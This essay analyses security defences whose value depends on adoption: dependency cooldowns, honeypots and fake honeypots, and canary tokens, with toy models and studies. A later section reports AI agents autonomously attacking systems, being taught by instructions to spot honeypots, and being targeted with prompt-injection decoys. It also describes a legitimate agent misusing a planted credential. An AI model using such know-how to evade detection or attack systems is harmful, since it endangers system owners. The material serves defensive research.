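Woodruff replied to Paterson that cooldown users rely on security companies. This bears on the second premise, because those companies do not wait even if every user does. In the discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, he accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding and says that this is their purpose for unpaid maintainers. He says that scanning companies detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, and that although both attacks had victims, timely discovery did not depend on them.

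This is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's account of the LiteLLM case, in which a company first reported the malware to PyPI after its own machine crashed. A scanner might well have caught the malware soon afterwards, but nobody can say how soon, or how long a version without the bug that caused the crash would have gone undetected.

Paterson replied that his main objection was to commercial users who wait two weeks while hobbyists do not. The hobbyists still get hurt, and if Woodruff is right about scanners, that harm serves no purpose. The two positions are compatible, because scanners may be enough to find most malware, and people who have never heard of cooldowns may still be harmed before they do.

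Another participant countered that someone who installs new releases at once might prefer other people to wait, because an attack that reaches fewer machines is worth less to the attacker. Nobody has measured whether this reduces the number of attacks, but if it does, cooldowns benefit the people who do not use them, which is the reverse of displacement.

In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad doubts that scanning companies can keep this up. The companies scan for publicity that brings in customers, and popular packages bring more publicity than obscure ones. Defenders of cooldowns answered that new firms would replace any that stopped, because scanning is cheap to start and anyone can check a finding. Neither side raised the concern that a free cooldown offers some of the protection these companies sell. If their income falls as cooldowns spread,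 h_s could fall too.

Users also probably won't all wait the same length of time. Those who wait three days are early installers relative to those who wait seven. If half of all users in the toy model wait three days and half wait seven, only scanners protect the three-day group, which faces a 22% risk. The seven-day group's risk is 0.06%, because it has the same three days of scanning followed by four days in which the first group is running the release.

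So each user does best by waiting a little longer than most others. Tanaka and colleagues saw cooldowns change from three or four days to seven. This fits that incentive, but a popular linter's recommendation of seven days explains it just as well. A participant in quad's discussion predicted the same drift for phased releases, with cautious organisations all moving to the last group.

### Attackers who wait too

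The third premise is the weakest, because attackers can wait too. Woodruff, writing as yossarian, first argued for cooldowns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* in November 2025, and a reader soon described how an attacker might respond. The malware could stay inactive until the usual cooldown had passed and hide its purpose from anyone who didn't run the code. Scanners could run the package on a machine with a false clock, the malware could then get the true time over the network, and so on. Datadog Security Labs later gave a similar warning about patient attackers.

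A dormant payload also removes the advantage of being one of the few who use a cooldown. Early installers notice nothing while the payload is dormant, so their discovery rate is zero no matter how many people wait.

Delaying the payload this way risks discovery before the malware has stolen anything. In the toy model, a payload that stays inactive through a three-day cooldown survives 22% of the time and then infects everyone. A payload that acts at once infects more people on average unless the adoption share exceeds about 0.86. If everyone waits seven days, staying inactive is never the better choice, because scanners would find 97% of inactive payloads in time. This assumes scanners are as good at finding inactive malware as active malware. If inactivity cuts their detection rate from 0.5 to 0.1 a day, staying inactive becomes the better choice once slightly more than half of users wait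 a week.

Attackers show little sign of adapting to cooldowns yet. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94% of the malicious packages attacked during installation. But most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, and people who hijack a well-known one may take more trouble. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, notes that npm's installer now blocks programs that run during installation unless the user allows them. That may soon force attackers to switch anyway to malware that runs later, which is easier to delay.

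Patient attacks already exist. In 2024, someone who had spent a long time winning a maintainer's trust planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A user of a pre-release version of Debian, a Linux distribution, found it after noticing slow logins. In its explanation of its new default, GitHub says a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system.

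An attacker can also avoid publishing anything that looks new. Schneider explains in *Dependency cooldowns* that the intruders who attacked Trivy, a security tool, replaced existing versions. Nesbitt found a related gap in Dependabot, which counted the age of GitHub Actions (reusable build steps) from the date of the underlying code change. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passed a seven-day cooldown.

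Registries can close some of these gaps. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which stops an attacker from adding malware to a version that has already aged. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI made the change before any confirmed attack had used this method.

### What past attacks can show

Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept the malware out in those cases. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived ones.

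These counts are good evidence of what a cooldown would have done for one more user at the time, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone used one. Early installers were common during these attacks, and the record does not separate the malware they found from the malware that scanners would have found anyway. The lists also leave out undiscovered attacks, which have the longest windows. The sample is small too. Even if Woodruff's ten cases had been chosen at random, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

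A reader raised the objection about adaptation with Woodruff, saying that he had used attacks from before cooldowns were common and assumed that cooldowns would work equally well afterwards. Woodruff accepted that there was a bias. He wrote that he had meant the figure as an observation about the past and would have thought half of it a very good result. He also expected cooldowns to hold up fairly well, because attackers have to choose between popular packages, where attacks are discovered quickly, and obscure ones, where discovery is slower but there are fewer victims. This is a reasonable argument that cooldowns will keep some value, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

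A better test would compare discovery times for similar malware before and after Dependabot changed its default in July 2026. If the first premise is right, malware should now take longer to discover in packages whose users mostly rely on Dependabot. Tanaka and colleagues' data can't be used for this test because they stop in April, before the change.

### The price of waiting

Most new releases are harmless, and some repair security holes. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a seven-day gate between the author's company and the public registries. The gate blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. Willison (2025) points out in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that when a release fixes a vulnerability, somebody could exploit that vulnerability while users wait to install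 the fix.

Dependabot and Renovate exempt security updates from the cooldown. The installer for the Elixir language lifts its cooldown when the package version a project already has turns out to be vulnerable. These exemptions depend on an advisory, a public notice that links a vulnerability to the version that fixes it.

Some fixes come out before their advisories. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which looked at Java packages, found that projects usually missed the chance to install such a fix before the vulnerability became public. They got the fix through routine updates, which a cooldown slows down. Of the methods studied, Dependabot's ordinary version updates had the shortest delay between release and adoption, though few projects used them. Update bots already leave a project on old code until someone merges their proposals,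 as *YUL* (2026) points out, and a cooldown adds days to that delay.

Another invented example shows how this affects the best length of wait. Of a million installed releases, ten are malicious and 10,000 contain an unannounced security fix. If each unfixed hole has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a break-in on any given day, each day of waiting leads to one break-in on average.

| When everybody waits | 0 days | 3 days | 7 days | 15 days |
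|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections from malicious releases | 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| Break-ins through unfixed holes | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 15 |

When everyone waits, restoring the protection a lone adopter would get takes a 15-day cooldown, which does more harm than no cooldown. The best universal wait is about three days. A lone adopter would do best with just over one day, and would suffer about 1.7 incidents in total. Losing early installers therefore leaves each adopter with somewhat less protection and a longer delay, but waiting is still worthwhile. These results change if unannounced fixes are more urgent than assumed here, or if malicious releases are rarer.

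Attackers could exploit the exemption for security fixes by presenting malware as an urgent repair, and they have more reason to do so as cooldowns spread. Responding to this worry, Woodruff said that a maintainer has to approve an advisory on GitHub, which is an obstacle unless the attacker has taken over the maintainer's whole account. People who override cooldowns by hand when they hear of a vulnerability can be tricked in a similar way by a false report.

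### Moving the wait to the registry

If everyone is going to wait, somebody could impose the wait once instead of leaving it to millions of settings files. The main alternatives differ in who runs a new release first, who does the work and how an urgent fix gets through.

| Arrangement | Who runs a release first | Who does the work | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown in each user's tools | People without one | Toolmakers and every project | The user or bot makes an exception |
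| Optional delay at the registry | Users who decline the delay | The registry | The user fetches it from the undelayed server |
| Upload queue | Nobody, or volunteers | The registry | Registry staff release it early |
| Phased release | A group that changes each time | Toolmakers | The user selects the version by hand |

Paterson argues for an upload queue, in which a registry holds each new release for some days before the public can install it. In the toy model this is a cooldown with *a* = 1, so a three-day queue on its own still lets through 22% of malicious releases. Detecting more of them requires people to use the delay well. The queue is fairer than a cooldown because no careless minority installs releases first, and nobody can bypass it by accident.

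Paterson suggests that the registry publish the changes in each waiting release, open it to scanners and volunteer testers, and notify all the project's maintainers. The notice could be the most useful of these measures. In most of these attacks, he writes, the maintainers had not authorised the release, so any maintainer who read the notice would immediately know that something was wrong. If these measures raised the discovery rate from 0.5 to 1.5 a day, a three-day queue would let through only 1.1% of malicious releases. The maintainers would also need a quick way to have the release stopped, which the Axios collaborator lacked.

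The usual precedent is Debian, where a package waits two to ten days before it moves from the "unstable" version of the system to "testing". People who run unstable get the package straight away, so this is not quite a queue in Paterson's sense, but these early installers have chosen the role. Debian's uploaders are also a small, trusted group, whereas anybody can publish on PyPI, which gains 700 to 800 new projects every day.

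Woodruff agrees that a queue would be more correct than cooldowns in users' tools, but thinks it would be much harder to achieve. Registry staff, who have little spare time, would have to decide which releases were urgent enough to skip it. Another participant predicted that if security researchers got early access, impatient users would claim to be researchers. Paterson answers that Debian has managed for decades on a small budget. He adds that Microsoft owns npm, and that the foundation that runs PyPI recently received $1.5 million from the AI company Anthropic, partly for this kind of security. He would also charge businesses for faster review. The automated checks would still run in full, and a paid reviewer would shorten the rest of the wait.

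The small Ruby registry gem.coop avoids judging which releases are urgent by offering a second address that holds every new release back for 48 hours. Users who need a fix sooner can take that one package from the main server. The burden on the registry is small, but users have to know that the fix exists, and everyone who stays on the main server is still an early installer.

npm has gone further, with a queue that lasts minutes. Since July 2026 it has scanned each new release before anyone can install it, and then publishes it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives the usual delay as about five minutes. OpenSourceMalware objects that people cannot review hundreds of detections a day at that speed, and that GitHub had earlier called fully automatic blocking too risky because of false alarms. GitHub's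 announcement allows longer for doubtful cases, which answers part of the objection, though it does not say how many there are or how long they wait.

A scan before release does not depend on early installers, so it keeps its value no matter how widespread adoption becomes. Attackers may be able to find a way past it by uploading test packages. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, would be harder for them to beat because it holds a release until a maintainer confirms it with a second login step. GitHub explains that a thief who has stolen only the credentials of an automated build system cannot complete that step. Staged publishing is optional for now, but every project could adopt it without weakening it for the others.

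Phased releases are meant to share the early risk more fairly. Under quad's proposal, each project's tools would spread updates over time so that different users go first on different occasions, instead of the careless always doing so. Many automatic updates now run at midnight UTC, quad argues, during the working day in much of Asia and the Pacific, so people there tend to get bad releases first. This argument assumes, as quad concedes, that few administrators randomise their schedules.

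The toy model suggests that deliberately having some users install early is worthwhile only where scanning is poor, as it may be for obscure packages and languages. If a newly chosen 5% of users install each release at once and the rest wait seven days, victims per 1,000 users fall from 1,000 to 522 when there are no scanners. With scanners at h_s = 0.5, they rise from 30 to 64, because the early installs add more victims than their warning prevents.

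Somebody has to inspect a release early, but it need not be someone whom a malicious release could harm. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) proposes that the maintainers of a few central packages fix the versions they depend on and review each update promptly, which would protect the many projects that rely on them and help expose malicious updates sooner. Paterson wants similar reviewers for AI agents, which increasingly download and follow files of written instructions. He runs a public collection of such files, and writes that asking the agents themselves to be careful with recent uploads "would be madness". He plans instead for moderators to check every upload for hidden commands and for the agent's owner to check it for leaked passwords and keys.

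## Honeypots and the share of machines that are decoys

Since a honeypot has no legitimate use, anyone who connects to it, apart from its administrator, is probably an intruder. An ordinary intrusion alarm has to pick out a few hostile actions among many innocent ones, while a honeypot receives hardly any innocent traffic. The honeypot also records what the intruder does.

Attackers have good reasons to avoid honeypots. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) explains that honeypots record methods an attacker may be saving for something important, and usually have controls that stop him from attacking other machines from there. The owner of a real machine might therefore protect it by making it look like a honeypot. Rowe and colleagues call this a fake honeypot and compare it to a vaccination. Unlike a vaccination, which also makes the neighbours safer, a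 fake honeypot may lead the attacker to attack neighbouring machines instead.

### Detecting intruders, studying them and scaring them off

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials of honeypots and similar decoys with 121 organisations. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics*, the agency wanted to know whether decoys help defenders see and hunt for intruders, and whether they change how attackers behave. Wide use of decoys affects these two benefits differently.

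The chance of detecting an intruder depends mainly on the share of machines in the network that are decoys. Suppose an intruder who can't tell decoys from real machines tries five machines at random. He hits at least one decoy 23% of the time if 5% of the machines are decoys, 67% of the time if 20% are, and 97% of the time if half are. Other companies' decoys don't change these odds unless they become so common that attackers learn to recognise them.

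Studying an intruder takes longer, because he has to stay in the honeypot and work. The returns also diminish, since researchers learn little new from the tenth honeypot to record the same attack. What they learn can help everyone, including people with no honeypots. But many honeypots run the same few free programs, so an attacker who learns to recognise one program can avoid every copy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an internet-wide survey that identified 7,605 honeypots running nine programs. Their owners had not updated 27% of them in the previous 31 months.

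Attackers are deterred only if they know or suspect that decoys exist. Deterrence may work even without decoys, and Rowe and colleagues suggest that spreading stories about fake honeypots would bring some of the benefit.

### When an attacker gives up

Rowe and colleagues model an attacker who considers all computers equally valuable and can always move on to another. Let *r* be the time he needs to scout a machine, *c* the time to break into it, and *m* the time he still has to spend on the current one. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the current machine being a honeypot, *v* the value to him of breaking into a honeypot relative to a real machine, and *d* a damage rate for the future trouble a honeypot causes him by recording his methods.

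A machine that may be a honeypot is worth 1 − p(1 − v) of a real one. Finishing the job costs m(1 + dp), including the expected damage. Starting again elsewhere costs r + c. He should therefore leave when

m > (r + c) · [1 − p(1 − v)] / (1 + dp).

In the article's example, reconnaissance takes one minute and a break-in 30, a honeypot is worth a fifth of a real machine, and *d* is 0.03. An attacker who thinks a honeypot is as likely as not should leave if more than 31 × 0.6 / 1.015 = 18.3 minutes of work remain. The article prints 18.6, which is 31 × 0.6, so the authors seem to have left out the damage term. The same rule gives these limits for other degrees of suspicion:

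| Attacker's suspicion that the machine is a honeypot | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He leaves if more than this many minutes remain | 28.4 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 6.0 |

At the start of an attack, a slight suspicion is enough reason for the attacker to leave, because he would spend only another minute on reconnaissance. With the full 30 minutes ahead of him, he should leave if he thinks there is a 4% chance that the machine is a honeypot. In the last six minutes, he should finish even if he is certain it is one. Rowe and colleagues are encouraged that a designer can easily make attackers more than half certain after 60% of an attack. But only about 12 minutes remain by then, and under their own rule the attacker should stay. To make him leave, the designer has to convince him within roughly the first 40% of the attack.

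A more careful attacker tests each machine before attacking it. Rowe and colleagues calculate that if half of all machines are honeypots, a test that is never wrong is worthwhile if it takes less than 4.5 minutes. This calculation also omits the damage term, and restoring it raises the limit to 0.5 × [30 × 0.5 × (1.015 / 0.6 − 1) − 1] = 4.69 minutes.

Even that looks low. An attacker who doesn't test spends 31.45 minutes on each machine, including expected damage, and gets 0.6 of a full compromise on average, so a full one costs him 52.4 minutes. If he uses a perfect test that takes *t* minutes, he has to examine two machines on average to find a real one, at a total cost of 2(1 + t) + 30. The two costs are equal when *t* is 10.2 minutes. Here is the same count for smaller shares of honeypots:

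| Share of machines that are honeypots | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per full compromise, no testing | 31.3 | 33.8 | 52.4 |
| Minutes per full compromise, 2.5-minute test | 33.5 | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Minutes per full compromise, free test | 31.0 | 31.1 | 32.0 |
| Longest test worth paying for, in minutes | 0.2 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

With no honeypots, a compromise takes 31 minutes. If half of all machines are honeypots, attackers who don't test for them manage 41% fewer compromises in the same time. With a 2.5-minute test they manage 16% fewer, and with a test that takes no time, only 3% fewer.

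If the effort needed to test whether a machine is a honeypot stays the same, more honeypots always mean more work for attackers. Honeypots become rarity-dependent only if their spread makes testing easier. This can happen because somebody has to develop the test, which is worth doing only once there are enough honeypots to avoid. If 10% of machines are honeypots and nobody tests, a compromise takes 33.8 minutes. If the share rises to 20% and this prompts somebody to write a test that takes no effort to run, the time falls to 31.3 minutes, and real machines are less safe than before.

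### Fake honeypots at 10% and at 50%

Fake honeypots slow attackers much less. Suppose 10% of machines are fakes and an attacker notices the clues as soon as he finishes his reconnaissance. He then needs 31.1 minutes per victim instead of 31, so he breaks into about 0.4% fewer machines. If he notices only after ten minutes' work, he breaks into about 4% fewer. The owners of the fakes escape, but nearly all the attacks they avoid are displaced onto other people.

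The rule for giving up also assumes that the next machine will not be a honeypot, since honeypots were rare in 2007. If every machine looked like a honeypot, an attacker would gain nothing by leaving, because the next machine would look the same. Fake honeypots are therefore rarity-dependent in the strong form, and they protect nobody if everyone uses them.

Rowe and colleagues estimate how common fake honeypots can become before attackers start checking for them. When 10% of machines are fakes, a second test to tell fakes from true honeypots is worthwhile for attackers only if it takes less than about 26 seconds. The researchers thought such a quick test was unlikely. They conclude that fakes are very useful when they make up 10% of machines or fewer, but that attackers will gain by testing for them at 50% or more. They show no calculation for the 50% threshold.

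The attacker may not need a test, because he can ignore the clues. Suppose that 1% of machines are true honeypots and that fakes look just like them. If another 10% are fakes, a suspicious machine has a 9% chance of being a true honeypot, which is above the 4% at which he should leave. If 50% are fakes, the chance is 2%, and he should attack. The next table uses the article's costs and includes the extra reconnaissance needed to find a machine without clues.

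| Share of machines that are true honeypots | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes at which attackers start ignoring the clues | 2.4% | 20% | 52% |

Fake honeypots work only because some suspicious machines really are honeypots. More real honeypots can support more fakes, so 10% and 50% are not fixed limits.

For the same reason, Rowe and colleagues expect true honeypots to become more effective as fakes become common. An attacker who has learned to ignore the signs of a honeypot will also ignore them on a true one, so its owner can record everything the attacker does. Past the threshold, fakes no longer protect their owners, but people who study attackers get more data. Total harm could fall if that data is useful enough, but the model does not include this benefit.

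There is little evidence from real attackers. Rowe and colleagues ran a honeypot on the internet and saw attacks on it decline over time. They say attackers may have been scared away, but many other things could have caused the decline.

### Professional attackers who knew about the decoys

Before 2021, researchers disagreed about whether deception such as honeypots works better when attackers don't know about it. One survey had reported that it works much better, while other researchers argued that a warned attacker would suspect traps everywhere. The Tularosa study tested this on more than 130 professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021).

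Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real machines when scanned, but every attack on them failed. Some participants in each group read a warning that there might be deception on the network, so the study had four conditions. Several real machines had an unpatched flaw that a well-known attack, EternalBlue, could exploit.

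| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| People who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys and had read the warning did worst on every measure. This counts strongly against the view that decoys stop working once attackers know about them. The evidence that a warning makes decoys work better is weaker. The warning cut EternalBlue alerts by 70% among participants facing decoys, but reported successes fell only from 2.3 to 1.9. The significant difference in EternalBlue alerts was between participants who had both decoys and a warning and those who had neither, so it does not isolate the warning's effect. Without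 decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that did not exist.

The warning changed how participants treated the decoys. Warned participants targeted twice as many decoys as the others (3.4 on average, against 1.7) and set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes rather than 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. The researchers count this as lost progress, though it could also mean that the warned participants avoided some traps.

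The decoys worked very well as detectors. Every participant who faced them set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Those machines got the benefit of fake honeypots, which are real machines disguised as decoys, without their owner having to disguise them.

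A one-day exercise can't show what attackers would do after years of meeting decoys. The participants had no time to develop a testing tool and were told not to discuss the task with one another. They faced no punishment if an alert gave them away. They also could not attack another company instead, so the study could not measure whether decoys push attackers towards other targets. More than half said their usual engagements last a week or longer, so the exercise was short even for a single job. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect some well-resourced groups to find ways round decoys, and think a warning with details of the decoys would probably make the decoys less effective.

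A smaller study hints at displacement. Reeves and Ashenden (2025), in *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, asked ten security professionals to plan a route through a map of a simulated company network. They then falsely announced that some points on the map were decoys and asked for a new plan. Four participants could no longer name a specific route. The other six chose longer routes, but a defender would not have needed more decoys to catch them. One participant said he might give up and find "a softer target". The study suggests how attackers may react, but six pairs of routes are too few to measure how often.

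### AI agents that meet decoys

AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, can now break into some systems without human help. Early results suggest that decoys fool these agents more easily than they fool people. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human red-teamers. According to the company's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page, the models fell for deception 78.5% of the time and the humans 37%. When a model identified a trap as it reasoned, it still attacked the trap about 73% of the time.

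AI agents may not stay bad at spotting decoys, because new instructions can teach them how. Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions of an attacking agent that used the same models and tools. The version with ordinary instructions identified 19% of honeypots. The version with instructions about known honeypots identified 97%, and it mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both versions saw nearly the same evidence, but the first did not know what it meant. A human attacker takes time to learn this, but anyone can copy instructions to thousands of agents at once. The honeypots in this test were well-known free programs, so the result may not extend to custom decoys.

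Some decoys rely on prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI agent will mistake for instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist it. They have reason to do this even if nobody uses decoys, because criminals use prompt injection against ordinary users. These decoys could therefore lose their value while they are still rare. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, target other weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory.

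The most successful recent defence uses decoys and secretly redirects attackers to a copy of their target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's code and design decoys for it. Once a visitor touched a decoy or otherwise behaved like an attacker, a router sent all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The researchers measured how often an AI attacker compromised the real application.

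| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. On the new tasks, its attacks worked in 12 of 20 runs, but always against the decoy copy. With decoys in place, it reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including five in which it had correctly identified something else as a decoy. Nine of its 40 defended runs on the first set of tasks were invalid or missing. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, but it had different instructions, so the model alone may not explain the difference.

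The attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but no method for detecting deception. They also didn't change identity during an attack. Roh and colleagues warn that an attacker who did so would start again as a new visitor. Attackers would have good reason to change identity if many sites adopted this defence. The experiment also didn't compare the defence with simply blocking the same visitors, so it can't show how much the decoys and the copy added.

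*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared closing a leak with replacing it with a decoy, using a small language model as the attacker. The target was a test service that leaked a real access key. The agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open and in none when it was closed. Putting a planted credential where the leak had been could not reduce theft any further, but it identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, another small model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and used the real leak. Even rare decoys may catch nobody if an easier route is available.

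Ghifiardi also found that an AI agent with a legitimate job used the planted credential instead of its valid key and lost its access. Honeypot alerts are reliable because innocent users have no reason to touch a decoy. As more people give AI agents access to their networks, more alerts may come from harmless agents, even if the number of honeypots stays the same.

### Whether cheap testing moves the thresholds

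Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, measured how much an AI attacker saves by automatically testing whether machines are honeypots. Their agent had a fixed budget and faced 20 machines, eight of them honeypots. It wasted an average of 50 cents on each honeypot it entered without a test, compared with about 4 cents with one. On a $5 budget, which allowed at most four successful break-ins, the agent broke into 3.7 real machines on average when it used the test and 2.3 when it chose targets at random. Each average comes from three runs, and the test's perfect score depended partly on a difference between honeypots and real machines that the researchers had built into their laboratory.

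The thresholds in the model of Rowe and colleagues depend only on relative costs, so they would not move if AI reduced the costs of reconnaissance, break-ins and testing by the same proportion. The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that a test can cost about a twelfth as much as an automated attack (4.2 cents compared with 50). For a 30-minute break-in, the same ratio gives a 2.5-minute test. If an attacker could run such a test before breaking in, it would be worthwhile once slightly more than one machine in ten was a honeypot. If the test took a tenth as long, it would be worthwhile at about one in a hundred.

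Some parts of the internet may already be past that point. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an estimate from a census of about 150,000 apparent industrial control devices that around one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous.

The limit for fake honeypots is harder to reach. At a 10% share, a test for fakes is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1.4% of a break-in, and the test used by Xie and colleagues costs about 8%. That test would have to become roughly six times cheaper and also recognise fakes, which none of these experiments included. But attackers can start ignoring the clues without any test, so cheap testing does not raise the shares at which fakes stop deterring them.

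Defenders can make it harder for attackers to test for decoys by using decoys that differ from one another. Bridges and Mitchell (2025), in *SoK*, describe the hope that language models would make honeypots convincing without the risks of exposing a real system. Designing decoys for one application typically cost Roh and colleagues between $2.00 and $2.40, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle. If every organisation had its own decoys, a test written for one organisation's might fail on another's. That advantage would shrink if everyone used the same model and its decoys shared features, because attackers could learn those features once and look for them everywhere.

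## Canary tokens and planted credentials

A canary token is a decoy, much smaller than a honeypot, whose only purpose is to raise an alert when somebody uses it. It can be a password, a document or a link. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how a software company plants them in code repositories, shared drives and build systems.

One popular kind of canary token looks like a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The supplier Thinkst creates the key in its own account and gives it no permissions, so a thief can do nothing with it. The customer leaves it in a file where a real key might be. If anyone tries it, Amazon logs the attempt and Thinkst sends the customer an alert with the network address it came from. According to Thinkst's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*, Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes. A planted document or link similarly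 contacts the supplier's server when somebody opens it.

Like honeypots, canary tokens have no legitimate use and so raise few false alarms. Rauti and Leppänen mention one exception in *A survey on fake entities*: employees may open a decoy file by accident. This happened at Grafana Labs, where several people set off tokens while looking around before the company had announced the tokens. Announcing tokens prevents such accidents but may tip off an attacker. Tokens in public repositories also cause false alarms, because many automated scanners search there for leaked keys.

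### When a stolen key is no longer worth using

Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) argues that attackers "have to try" any keys they find, or they might miss a golden opportunity. Whether they do depends on how many of the keys are canaries. Let *q* be that share, *v* the value to the attacker of using a real key, and *L* what an alert costs him, such as lost access or a risk of arrest. Using a key he has found brings him (1 − q)v − qL on average, which is positive only when

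q < v / (v + L).

If an attacker loses nine times as much from triggering an alert as he gains from using a real key, he should stop using the keys he finds once 10% of them are canaries.

An owner can work out how many canaries this takes. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) point out in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* that someone who picks at random among *m* real credentials and *k* canaries picks a canary with probability k / (m + k). Substituting this for *q* shows that using a key stops being worthwhile for the thief when k/m exceeds v/L. In the example, that threshold is one canary for every nine real keys. If an alert would set the thief back by only a hundredth of a key's value, the owner would need 100 canaries for every real key.

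Thieves differ in how much they lose by triggering an alert. Suppose 1,000 thieves find one key each. If they trigger an alert, 300 would lose nine times the value of a real key, another 300 twice its value, and the other 400 a tenth of it. These groups break even on using a key when 10%, 33% and 91% of keys, respectively, are planted.

| Share of keys that are canaries | 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
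|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves who use the key they find | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 0 |
| Alerts | 0 | 50 | 140 | 200 | 0 |
| Real keys used | 1,000 | 950 | 560 | 200 | 0 |

As canaries become more common, alerts rise at first, because the thieves who carry on are more likely to hit one, and then fall to nothing as more thieves are deterred. The most cautious thieves give up first, so alerts come increasingly from people with little to lose. A company that judged its canaries by the number of alerts would therefore think them useless when they were preventing the most theft.

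If thieves can't tell which organisations plant canaries, they will respond to the average share of planted credentials across all organisations. Organisations without canaries then benefit too, as car owners without a hidden transmitter did. By this reasoning, an adopter's risk falls as more organisations plant canaries, so canaries are not rarity-dependent. Total harm may fall by less than that risk, because a thief who no longer trusts stolen keys can look for a software flaw instead.

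The break-even share of canaries is higher for a thief who tries many keys at once. If he has 17 keys and an alert sets him back by the value of nine real ones, however many canaries he triggers, he gains by using them all as long as fewer than about 47% are canaries. The owner can lower that figure by cancelling the real keys as soon as the first alert arrives, provided the thief has not already got what he wanted.

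A website that used honeywords would store several decoy passwords beside each real one, so most of its stored passwords would be canaries. With 19 decoys per account, a thief who stole the password file and chose one of an account's passwords at random would have a 95% chance of choosing a decoy. But *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform has adopted honeywords in more than a decade of research, so they are untested at scale.

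### What thieves do with planted keys

Thieves who collect keys automatically seem to try whatever they find. *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site* (nelson.cloud) reports a first alert about two minutes after a canary key was put on a public website, and about ten alerts within an hour. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports a larger case, in which thieves took 52 sets of canary AWS credentials from a small group of honeypots in six days in August and September 2026. One machine took 17 sets and within ten seconds was trying to run Amazon's cheapest AI model with them. AWS refused all 19 of its requests.

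hrbrmstr suggests that such thieves may be checking which keys work before selling them. An alert costs them next to nothing, because they can rent another machine, so canaries would have to outnumber real keys many times over to put them off. Their behaviour supports Thinkst's premise for this kind of thief, but a careful intruder inside a company has more to lose.

Grafana Labs caught an intruder of that second kind in April 2025. He had exploited a flaw in an automated build job to copy the company's secrets, then ran a program to check which keys worked. One of them was a canary, one of thousands the company had planted, according to its *Grafana security update* (2025). Grafana Labs credits the canary's alert with revealing where he got in and letting its staff contain the intrusion within minutes. The investigation found no changes to code and no access to customer data.

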